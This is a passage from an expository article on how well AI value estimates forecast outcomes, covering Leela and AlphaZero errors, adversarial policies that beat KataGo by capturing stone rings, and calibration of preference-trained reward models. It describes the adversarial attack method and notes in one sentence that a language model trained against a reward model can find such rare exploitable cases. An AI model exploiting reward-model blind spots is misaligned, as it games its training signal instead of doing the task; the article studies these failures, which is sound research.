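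Information about the players can matter much more than the skew in Park's study, which is typically two percentage points. In an even position, a player rated 200 points higher has an expected score of about 76% by the standard rating formula, so a forecast that ignores the rating difference is off by about 26 percentage points. The engine score also leaves out the time on the clock, which could decide a game between people when both sides have a minute left.

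Each added input requires more data. Measuring the skew of a single position with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 10,000 games. Popular openings on Lichess have that many, but most middlegame positions occur only once. For those, a forecaster has to learn from features that many positions share, such as an exposed king or a best move that is hard to find, and then check the forecasts separately for different kinds of position and player.

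## Where value estimates fail on unfamiliar positions

An engine's forecasts can be wrong in two ways. The score may rank positions correctly while the curve that converts it to a probability is wrong, for example when a curve fitted to engine games is applied to amateur games. Or the score itself may be wrong, so that a drawn position scores higher than a won one. Fitting a new curve corrects only the first kind of error (see the previous section). The second kind is most common in positions unlike those in the training data, where an engine can give itself a near-certain probability of winning and then lose.

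### Why a new curve can't correct the order

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with tablebases of solved endgames. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's network gave these values:

| Move | Result with perfect play | Value v | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | Draw | 0.91 | 96% |
| Kd3 | Win | 0.85 | 93% |
| Kd5 | Win | 0.39 | 69% |

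The correct expected scores are 50%, 100% and 100%. Every increasing curve still ranks Kc3 first. If the curve may also be flat, its best fit to these three moves is to give each their average, 83%, which is right on average but doesn't help choose a move. A curve that dipped at 0.91 would correct Kc3 but make the forecast wrong for every won position with the same value.

More search did correct the order. After about 12,000 simulations, Leela had looked far enough ahead to choose a winning move.

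### Every position in tic-tac-toe

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which has so few positions that they could check the value of every one. AlphaZero soon played perfectly and drew against a perfect opponent, but many of its value estimates were still wrong.

Error here is the squared difference between v and the true result, which can range from 0 to 4. A noticeable group of positions had errors above 3.5. If the player to move has a won position, an error that large means v is below −0.87, which corresponds to an expected score under 6.5%. The reported figures imply that about 4% of all positions had errors above 3. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had seldom or never visited in training.

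AlphaZero could play perfectly despite these errors because good play avoids most of the positions where they occur. The policy also often picked the winning move in positions where the value output predicted defeat. AlphaZero's loss function trains the policy and value outputs separately, with no term to make them agree. Search also hides value errors, since in tic-tac-toe even a short search often reaches the end of the game. An engine's playing strength is therefore weak evidence that its values are accurate in positions it avoids.

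Perfect play is a slightly unfair standard, because AlphaZero learns to forecast its own imperfect games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues built a Go position that Black can always win with a simple strategy. When KataGo played itself from that position, Black lost 40% of the games, so a 60% forecast of a Black win would be calibrated for those games. The difference between perfect play and self-play explains little in tic-tac-toe. If a player can complete a line at once and the policy picks that move, forecasting a near-certain loss for that player is wrong under both standards.

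The network was large enough to learn the right values. When Grupen and colleagues started training games from random legal positions, errors above 3 almost disappeared. That isn't practical in larger games, so they tried two changes to ordinary training. AlphaZero sometimes chose moves by value alone, and for each position it also trained on the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose estimated value differed most from the original's. Together, these changes reduced the share of positions with errors above 3 to 0.6%.

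Researchers looked for value errors in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four by forcing a trained AlphaZero to play the move its search ranked lowest. After 100,000 games of each, they had found 10,241 different endgame positions in tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four where the value estimate had a squared error above 1. Large errors were therefore easy to find, but we can't tell how common they are because the researchers don't report how many positions they checked.

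### Chess endgames, locked positions and missing pieces

Haque and colleagues tested a weak and a strong Leela network on 20.7 million positions from nine endgames with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The weak network had barely begun training, and the strong one was the best of its series at the time.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
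|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Search cut the strong network's move errors from one position in 435 to one in 29,000. The table counts only move errors, so it leaves out wrong values that didn't change the move chosen.

Rare kinds of position were harder here too. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2.0% of the draws but only 0.15% of the wins. When it searched with 1,600 simulations, its error rate in the draws fell to about 0.001%.

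A short search can also choose a worse move than the policy's top choice. In one position a pawn move wins, and the policy rated it highest. But the network gave a slightly higher value to a king move that only draws (0.146 against 0.105). Searches of up to 1,600 simulations therefore chose the king move, and Leela settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations.

Such endgames are close to the positions Leela trains on, but Penrose positions are not. These are artificial chess positions, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, where an engine's usual estimate of who is winning is misleading. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 Penrose positions and fortresses. AlphaZero solved under 4% of them, even with a million simulations per position.

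They examined two of the positions in detail with a weaker version of AlphaZero that had a shorter training run. Both positions are draws with correct play. In one, the raw value forecast a win for White, and search corrected it to a draw. In the other, search changed the raw value's forecast from a win to a loss, which was also wrong.

AlphaZero solved 96% of the set once some of its training games started from these positions, without being given the solutions. The extra training helped with the kinds of position it included but did little for others. When Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero on a random part of the set and tested it on the rest, it solved 88%, but it solved only 12% when they trained it on one type of Penrose position and tested it on another.

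Games at material odds, in which one side starts without some of its pieces, are less artificial. Leela Chess Zero's developers found that it still played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but played poorly without its bishops, a much smaller handicap. This is probably because bishops start behind their own pawns, so in a normal game they are almost never missing while those pawns are still in place, whereas knights can be captured early. The developers judged only the quality of play. Testing Leela's value estimates would require the results of many odds games.

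### How KataGo lost games it forecast it would win

The clearest failure of calibration comes from Go, where Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat the KataGo engine. They used AlphaZero's method, changed mainly so that the adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

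The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the computer rules KataGo was using. The attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move in every game, but it won only three. It forecast a win by 135 points on average when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's value head forecast that it would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%. So a network could learn to forecast these games accurately if it trained on them.

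The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which used a different strategy. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it.

This adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting far beyond human strength. It also beat the version with the passing rule, and it won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo used ten million simulations per move. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and a novice among the researchers beat it. An expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on a public server.

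For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before its ring of stones was captured. Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information travels around the ring, which makes the ring look safe. Wang and colleagues found positions where changing a single stone breaks the ring and dramatically alters the evaluation, even though the best move and the safety of every group stay the same.

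For most of the game, KataGo's 99% estimate was a reasonable judgement of the position but a bad forecast of the result. In one game the researchers analyse, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move at any time before move 189. In a sample of games against the strongest adversary, its last chance to win came an average of about eight moves before the capture. Until then, a perfect player in KataGo's place would have won. KataGo might also have won 99% of the time against a copy of itself, because the copy would have been as unlikely as KataGo to attack the ring. The forecast failed because KataGo was facing a different kind of opponent. In the last few moves before the capture, the estimate was wrong even assuming perfect play.

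### What the confident mistakes cost

If KataGo forecasts a 99% chance of winning a game and then loses, the log loss is 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. If KataGo had forecast 99% throughout the 1,000 games above, its average log loss would have been 4.48. A constant forecast of 2.7%, its actual win rate, would have averaged 0.12.

Wang and colleagues graphed the log loss of KataGo's forecasts by the number of moves left in the game, and compared it with the same curve for games that KataGo played against itself. In games that the adversary won, the loss stayed well above the self-play curve for most of the game. It came down close to it only 40 to 50 moves from the end. (Play usually continues for some time after the capture.)

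The graph exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because one curve includes only games that KataGo lost. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a high log loss in the games where its favourite loses. If KataGo had forecast a 99% chance of winning and lost only 1% of games, its log loss in each lost game would still have been 4.6. KataGo's actual loss rate of 97% is the evidence that it was miscalibrated.

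Refitting the calibration curve wouldn't help much. A curve that mapped 99% to 3% would fit games against this adversary but ruin the forecasts for all other games. Someone who knew the opponent could use a separate curve, but it still wouldn't account for the most important factor, whether KataGo has a ring of stones that the opponent can capture.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the defence seemed to work, as the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

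Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest adversary. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might cause the weakness, so they used self-play to train a vision transformer from scratch, because it can relate distant points directly.

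| Version attacked | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attacks capture rings. A new attack succeeded against every version, but the rows aren't a ranking of the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the versions used different amounts of search. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move.

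The defences did make attacks harder. Another new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. The transformer result suggests that convolution isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, since an engine's weaknesses are unlikely to be exposed when all its opponents share them.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed the two types of network. They trained a convolutional network and a mixed one on a million human games, then had each play the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. This is a large improvement against a fixed opponent, but they didn't train a new adversary. KataGo's first defence did even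 better on that kind of test and then lost to an adversary with further training.

Win rates also don't show whether a defence improved the forecasts. If KataGo lost 47% of its games to an adversary and forecast a 53% chance of winning each one, it would be easy to beat but well calibrated. Testing whether the forecasts improved would require a reliability diagram for games against each new adversary.

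### Does it matter if such positions are rare?

Rings of this kind matter little to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, because they almost never appear there. Wang and colleagues call them "very uncommon in normal play". Suppose that when KataGo forecasts a 99% chance of winning, it wins 99% of the games without a ring but only 2.7% of the games with one. If one in 1,000 of these games contains a ring, KataGo wins 98.9% of them overall. A tester would need over 40,000 independent games to detect the difference from 99% with reasonable confidence.

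The same arithmetic explains how the weakness went unnoticed. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years after its 2019 release before anyone exploited the weakness. The failure hardly ever occurs in ordinary games, so a good reliability diagram for those games can't rule it out.

The reply fails once someone benefits from finding those positions. An opponent who knows the trick can produce a ring in almost every game, instead of one in 1,000. Something similar can happen without an opponent when a developer trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model.

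Large errors also occur in ordinary chess positions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found one in a master-level game. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

### Possible warning signs

Fluri and colleagues found this error without knowing the correct evaluation. They looked for pairs of chess positions that should have the same value, such as a position without pawns and its mirror image, and compared Leela's values after a search of 400 positions. If the two values differ by 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, at least one is wrong by 0.25 or more.

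| Pair | Pairs tested | Differ by over 0.1 | Differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected (no pawns) | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| White and Black exchanged | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The positions in the first row were artificial, and the rest came from a database of games. Searching eight times as many positions reduced disagreements by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for disagreements found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

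If a value network gives different estimates for rotations of the same position, at least one estimate is wrong, but matching estimates can still share an error. KataGo would probably misjudge a ring of Go stones in the same way in every orientation, because the stones still form a ring after the board is rotated.

A gap between the network's raw value and the value after search is another possible sign. It would have flagged both of Zahavy and colleagues' Penrose positions, including the one the search also got wrong. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used a similar comparison to find errors in Go. They added two pointless stones to positions from AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and used a search of 800 simulations to confirm that the stones barely changed the win rate. When KataGo used 50 simulations, they could make it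 play a losing move in 58% of the games.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a bad move. A more basic problem with the comparison is that the longer search uses a network that may be wrong in the same way. Lan and colleagues partly avoided this by making the search consider the best move from the original position, a hint that isn't available in a real game.

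KataGo's search and network were often wrong about the same positions when it faced the ring attack. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had one last chance to win and had missed it with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations per move. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five. KataGo's estimate of its own short-term error would probably miss such positions too, because it is trained on search results from a few moves later.

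Comparing separately trained networks may catch errors that a single network repeats. In the ring games, the adversary's forecasts changed more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident, so the two networks disagreed long before the capture. But the adversary's network existed only because somebody had already found the attack. Other strong Go programs are a weaker check, since people have used the same trick to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several more. Networks trained to differ might be more useful. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten AlphaZero players as a team, rewarding them for reaching different positions, and the players found different solutions to hard puzzles. The researchers used this variety to choose better moves but didn't test whether it could warn of errors.

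Any such warning is also less reliable because the errors are rare. Suppose an engine badly misjudges one position in 10,000, and the warning appears for 90% of those positions and 1% of the others. Fewer than one warning in 100 would then be correct. That might be acceptable if a warning only triggers a longer search, but not if a person has to check each one.

An alarm can improve the forecasts even if most of its warnings are false. Among positions with a 99% forecast, a tester could compare the engine's win rates with and without the alarm. If the engine won 90% of the positions that set off the alarm and 99.1% of the rest, a new calibration curve could take the alarm as a second input and lower the forecast only where it goes off. The forecasts would still be wrong where an error sets off no alarm, as in the five positions that KataGo misplayed after a billion simulations.

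## What the score of a preference-trained reward model means

When an engine misjudges a position, the result of the game eventually reveals the mistake. Responses to prompts have no such result, so most reward models learn from comparisons, in which annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. What a reward model's score means depends on what those comparisons can determine.

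### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive strength. The probability that an annotator picks A over B is A's share of their combined strength, so a response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. A network can output any real number, so developers treat its score r as the logarithm of the strength:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

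Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives the logistic form. Training then looks for the weights that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. If d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln σ(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

Lambert points out that programmers use both versions and that they are mathematically identical. The loss is 0.13 when d is 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when d is −2.

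The reward model's training loss is the log loss of a forecast about the annotator's choice. Log loss is strictly proper, so if 75% of annotators would pick A over B, the expected loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. For 90%, the gap is 2.20. But many datasets record only one choice per pair, and the loss on a single choice keeps falling as the gap in favour of the chosen response grows. The gaps stay finite because the same weights have to fit many similar pairs, including some where the annotator made the opposite choice. A network that memorises individual pairs becomes overconfident, and Lambert notes that developers usually train on the data only once to avoid this.

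The loss used to train a reward model on preferences depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to both scores leaves that difference unchanged, so a single score doesn't correspond to any probability. The constant can even be different for every prompt, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts. In practice one network scores every prompt, so similar prompts probably get similar constants, but the loss doesn't ensure this. Chess engines don't have this problem, because swapping the two players has to reverse the sign of the score, which fixes zero as an even position.

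The free constant can mislead developers who train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose three models give responses A and B scores of 1 and 0, 6 and 5, and −4 and −5. Each pair of scores implies that 73% of annotators would pick A, yet the three scores for A have a standard deviation of 5. The remedy is to add a training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, calls this remedy crucial and often overlooked. With the penalty, a score of zero means roughly "average for this pair", and a response with that score could still be terrible.

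### Which event the probability describes

A preference-trained reward model predicts how likely an annotator like those in the data, following the same instructions, would be to pick one response over a particular alternative. The reference population therefore includes the annotators, the prompts and the language models that wrote the responses.

A preference forecast is weak evidence of correctness. Annotators might prefer a polite wrong answer to a rude wrong one 88% of the time, and split evenly between two correct proofs. Lambert also describes reward models trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. For these, σ(d) forecasts which answer is correct, given that exactly one is, so two answers with equal scores get 50% each even if both are wrong.

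A calibrated forecast of 70% doesn't show that 70% of people prefer the response. Suppose a reward model gives 70% to the first response in each of 100 pairs, and all annotators prefer the first response in 70 of the pairs and the second in the other 30. The forecasts are calibrated, but the annotators agree on every pair, so the 70% reflects only the model's uncertainty. In a different set of pairs, it might reflect real disagreement. One vote per pair isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

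Some datasets collect several votes and keep only the majority's choice, which again changes the event being predicted. If 70% of annotators prefer a response, it wins a majority of three votes 78% of the time. A model trained on the majority labels should predict 78%, and someone who reads that as the share of annotators who prefer the response will overestimate their agreement.

The same gap between two responses' scores can also imply different preference probabilities for different annotators. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) divides the gap by a number u that the model learns for each group of annotators with similar values. With a gap of 1, the probability of preferring the higher-scored response is 88% for a group with a u of 0.5 and 62% for a group with a u of 2.

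### Dividing the gap by a temperature

Suppose a developer collects new comparisons in which the score gap is 2. The reward model forecasts that annotators will pick the higher-scored response 88% of the time, but they pick it only 75% of the time. A 75% forecast corresponds to a gap of 1.10, so dividing all scores by 2/1.10, or about 1.82, corrects the forecast. This divisor is called the temperature, T, and the new forecast for a gap d is σ(d/T).

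| Gap | Original forecast | Forecast with T = 1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 63% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

The data in this example support only the row for a gap of 2. If annotators pick the higher-scored response 80% of the time when the gap is 4, no single temperature fits both rows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a more flexible alternative, isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises.

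Developers choose the temperature that minimises log loss on comparisons they didn't train on. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs, then measures log loss and Brier score on 11,535 pairs from other prompts. Changing the temperature never changes which response has the higher score, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting a single parameter doesn't take much data. With 1,000 independent pairs, the 75% in the example would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But pairs from the same prompt, like positions from the same game, are not independent. According to Lambert, annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 related pairs.

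Stockfish's developers do something similar when they refit their curve after the engine's scores change scale. However, the refitted curve gives probabilities for each position, while a temperature gives them only for pairs. Stockfish's developers also get results from games they already run for testing, whereas a reward model's developers have to pay annotators.

Two other problems are harder to fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that the right curve can depend on the type of prompt. Suppose that, for a gap of 2, annotators agree with the reward model 90% of the time on coding and 60% on creative writing. A temperature of 1.82 predicts 75% for both, the same fault as fitting a single curve to engine and amateur games together. The curve can also become inaccurate even if the reward model doesn't change, because training changes the policy and its responses become less like the ones developers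 used to fit the curve.

Forecasts can be fairly well calibrated without any such adjustment. *RewardUQ* tested reward models built on language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 62,000 comparisons. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. The smaller models were slightly overconfident when their forecasts were far from 50%. The test counts each pair twice, once in each order, because if the preferred response always came first, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin.

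### A test with four responses

Thies and colleagues tested calibration on a harder benchmark, RewardBench 2, in which a reward model must find the one correct response among four. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, 2026) reports that accuracy on the benchmark correlates strongly with a reward model's usefulness for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. Thies and colleagues included all the Bradley–Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard but left out the "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct.

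With more than two responses, the Bradley–Terry model becomes the Plackett–Luce model, and the probability that response i is the best is

P(i is best) = e^(r_i) / (sum of e^(r_j) over all four responses)

Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. (The study's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials. That version would change whenever someone added a constant to the scores, and it could produce negative probabilities. It is probably shorthand, because the study notes elsewhere that networks usually output logarithms of strengths.)

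Thies and colleagues put the forecasts for all four responses into ten bins and computed the ECE. The ten best-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Across models, calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but some models did well on one measure and less well on the other. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for "Focus", which tests whether a model notices off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer can be partly safe or partly on topic, so its score can rise gradually with its quality, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

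The apparent overconfidence in mathematics may have another explanation. The benchmark's labels record which response is correct, but the reward models predict which response annotators prefer. If annotators often preferred a clear, confident solution with an error in it, a reward model that had learned their preferences perfectly would look overconfident. The test can't distinguish that model from one that predicts its annotators' preferences badly.

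The ECE values can also mislead, even apart from the usual problems with bins. Exactly one response in four is correct, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would forecast 25% each time and have an ECE of zero. Pooling the four responses also makes overconfidence look smaller. Suppose a model always gives its top-scoring response 90% and the other three 3.3% each, but the top-scoring response is correct only 70% of the time. Forecasts for the top-scoring responses are off by 20 percentage points, but they are only a quarter of all forecasts. The other responses are each correct 10% of the time, so their forecasts are off by 6.7 points and the overall ECE is 0.10. The test also uses each model's scores without rescaling them, and fitting one temperature per model could remove some of the differences between models.

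### Learning how strong a preference is

The recorded choice shows which response an annotator preferred but not by how much. Developers have tried to add this information by including a margin in the loss. Lambert gives the example of Meta's language model Llama 2, whose reward model used the loss −ln σ(d − m). Here d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and the margin m is larger for clearer preferences. If annotators rated the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, m could be 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

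A margin may improve the ranking, but it makes the gap between scores a misleading forecast of annotators' preferences. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B and every comparison between them has a margin of 1. The best gap then rises from 1.10 to 1.78, which would imply that 86% prefer A. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin according to how much better the network predicts the text of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. For role-playing dialogue, this improved preference rankings by 13% over the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but a temperature would still be necessary to get probabilities.

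Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of preference strengths. They sort comparisons by a sign of strength, such as how quickly the annotator answered, and train the network to give stronger preferences larger gaps. To allow for some people being faster than others, they can sort each annotator's comparisons separately. For two comparisons with gaps d₁ and d₂, where the first preference is stronger, training maximises

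e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator stands for a dummy comparison with a gap of zero, which pushes both gaps above zero. With only one comparison, the expression reduces to σ(d), the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

They tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, and repeated each experiment 30 times. Sorting pairs by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. It also took about 30% fewer pairs to match that model's final accuracy, although it requires several annotations per pair. Sorting by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings.

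Agreement is an imperfect measure of preference strength, since everyone might slightly prefer the same response. The method also tries to learn the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, not probabilities. Kaufmann and colleagues measure its success on artificial data by the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes, which would be the same if every score were ten times too large.

### Predicting a rating

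A reward model can also predict how people would rate a response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a network that gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A over B) = sum over ratings s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

Suppose A gets a 5 or a 1 with equal probability and B always gets a 3. Both average 3, and A wins half the time, but the rating probabilities also show that A might be excellent or terrible. A tie counts as a win for neither, so the predicted win probabilities for A and B can sum to less than one.

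The network can learn these probabilities from comparisons alone, but comparisons don't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. A second version therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to some of the training data and trains the network to keep its ratings in the matching part of the scale. Adding the labels changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by less than one percentage point at all four model sizes tested. This accuracy measures only how well the network ranks responses, whereas the labels are meant to make its ratings reflect absolute quality.

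### Representing disagreement

A single score per response can't represent every pattern of disagreement. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and so predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in each pair.

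Three separate reward functions, one for each group, would reproduce the shares exactly. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train such an ensemble without knowing who the annotators are. Each reward model counts as a weighted vote for the response it scores higher, and the goal is for a response's share of the vote to match the share of annotators who prefer it. They train the models one at a time, each on the error that the previous ones leave.

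Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models on four datasets, one of which used simulated annotators. The majority's share of the votes averaged from 63% in the most divided dataset to 84% in the least. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single model, which always votes with the majority. If 70% of annotators prefer a response, that model's vote of 100% has a squared error of 0.09. Ensembles of two to four models already did better than the single model on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

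The limit applies only to a model whose forecasts are always 0% or 100%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model could forecast 70% for the same pair and have no error, so the results don't show that an ensemble forecasts shares better than one well-calibrated model. The ensemble's advantage is that developers can train a separate language model on each reward function and offer users different kinds of answer. The measured errors also include noise from the small number of annotators. With four annotators and a true share of 70%, even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.05.

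A developer who only needs the share can train a model to forecast it directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this with language models that act as judges. Reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward outperformed temperature scaling and two other recalibration methods. With the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the mean squared error was 0.076, so the forecasts were still typically off by about 28 percentage points. A reward based on log loss did worse, probably because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable.

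### When the scale matters

Developers often use a reward model only to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration doesn't affect it, just as it doesn't affect an engine's choice of move. Calibration still matters to someone who wants to know how good the chosen response is, and selection itself affects that estimate, as a later section explains. Three other common uses depend on more than the order of the scores.

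Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold of 3 as training data. If answers to coding prompts score between 4 and 8 and poems score between −1 and 2, the developer keeps every coding answer and no poems, even if the model ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly. Rescaling the scores with a temperature can't fix this, because preference training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. The developer needs labels of absolute quality, or a comparison with a fixed reference answer to each prompt.

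Testers also average scores over prompts to compare language models. If two models answer the same prompts, subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels the constant for each prompt, but the average still depends on the sizes of the gaps. Suppose model A leads by 6 on one prompt and trails by 2 on two others. Its average lead is +0.67, which favors A. Converting each gap to a probability that annotators prefer A gives 99.8%, 12% and 12%, an average of 41%, which favors B. If the probabilities are calibrated, averaging them is the right way to estimate which model annotators would pick more often.

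Reinforcement learning is the third, because developers usually trade the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, and π_ref is the reference model's. For one prompt, training maximises

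sum over responses of π × (r − β ln(π/π_ref))

Define a new policy π* = π_ref × e^(r/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy satisfies

π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

Adding a constant to every score for the prompt doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which Z removes. Changing the scale of the scores does affect the policy. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and β is 1, a score gap of 2 makes the policy produce the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. The earlier temperature correction reduces this to 75%, the same as the share of annotators who prefer that response.

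Tuning β can correct an error in the overall scale of the scores, but not errors that differ between prompts. Setting β to 1.82 has the same effect as dividing the scores by 1.82, so an error in scale does no harm once developers have found the best β. But in the example of coding and creative writing, with a single β, the policy would move just as far from the reference model for a creative writing preference that 60% of annotators share as for a coding preference that 90% share. Correcting both would take a temperature of 0.91 for coding and 4.93 for creative writing.

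Kaufmann and colleagues add a case in which the outcomes of the policy's actions are uncertain. Suppose a risky action has a 90% chance of a good result worth 2 and a 10% chance of a bad result, while a safe action always gives a result worth 1. If the bad result is worth −5, the risky action averages 1.3, so it is better. If the bad result is worth −10, the risky action averages 0.8, so the safe action is better. The three results rank in the same order in both cases.

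There is still little evidence of how much these errors matter in practice. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on trained language models to future work, and *RewardUQ* tested reward models without training any policy on them. Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies in three simulated robot tasks and one driving task. Reward models that learned preference strength generally led to better behaviour, but with only five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

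## Process reward models and value functions as forecasts of success

The answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, much as a game is won or lost, whereas which of two responses is better can be a matter of opinion. When a language model is partway through a solution, its chance of reaching the correct answer is the closest counterpart to an engine's win probability. Process reward models and value functions can both estimate this chance. The unfinished solution corresponds to the position, the language model (the policy) to the player, and the correctness of the final answer to the result of the game.

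### Estimating the chance by sampling

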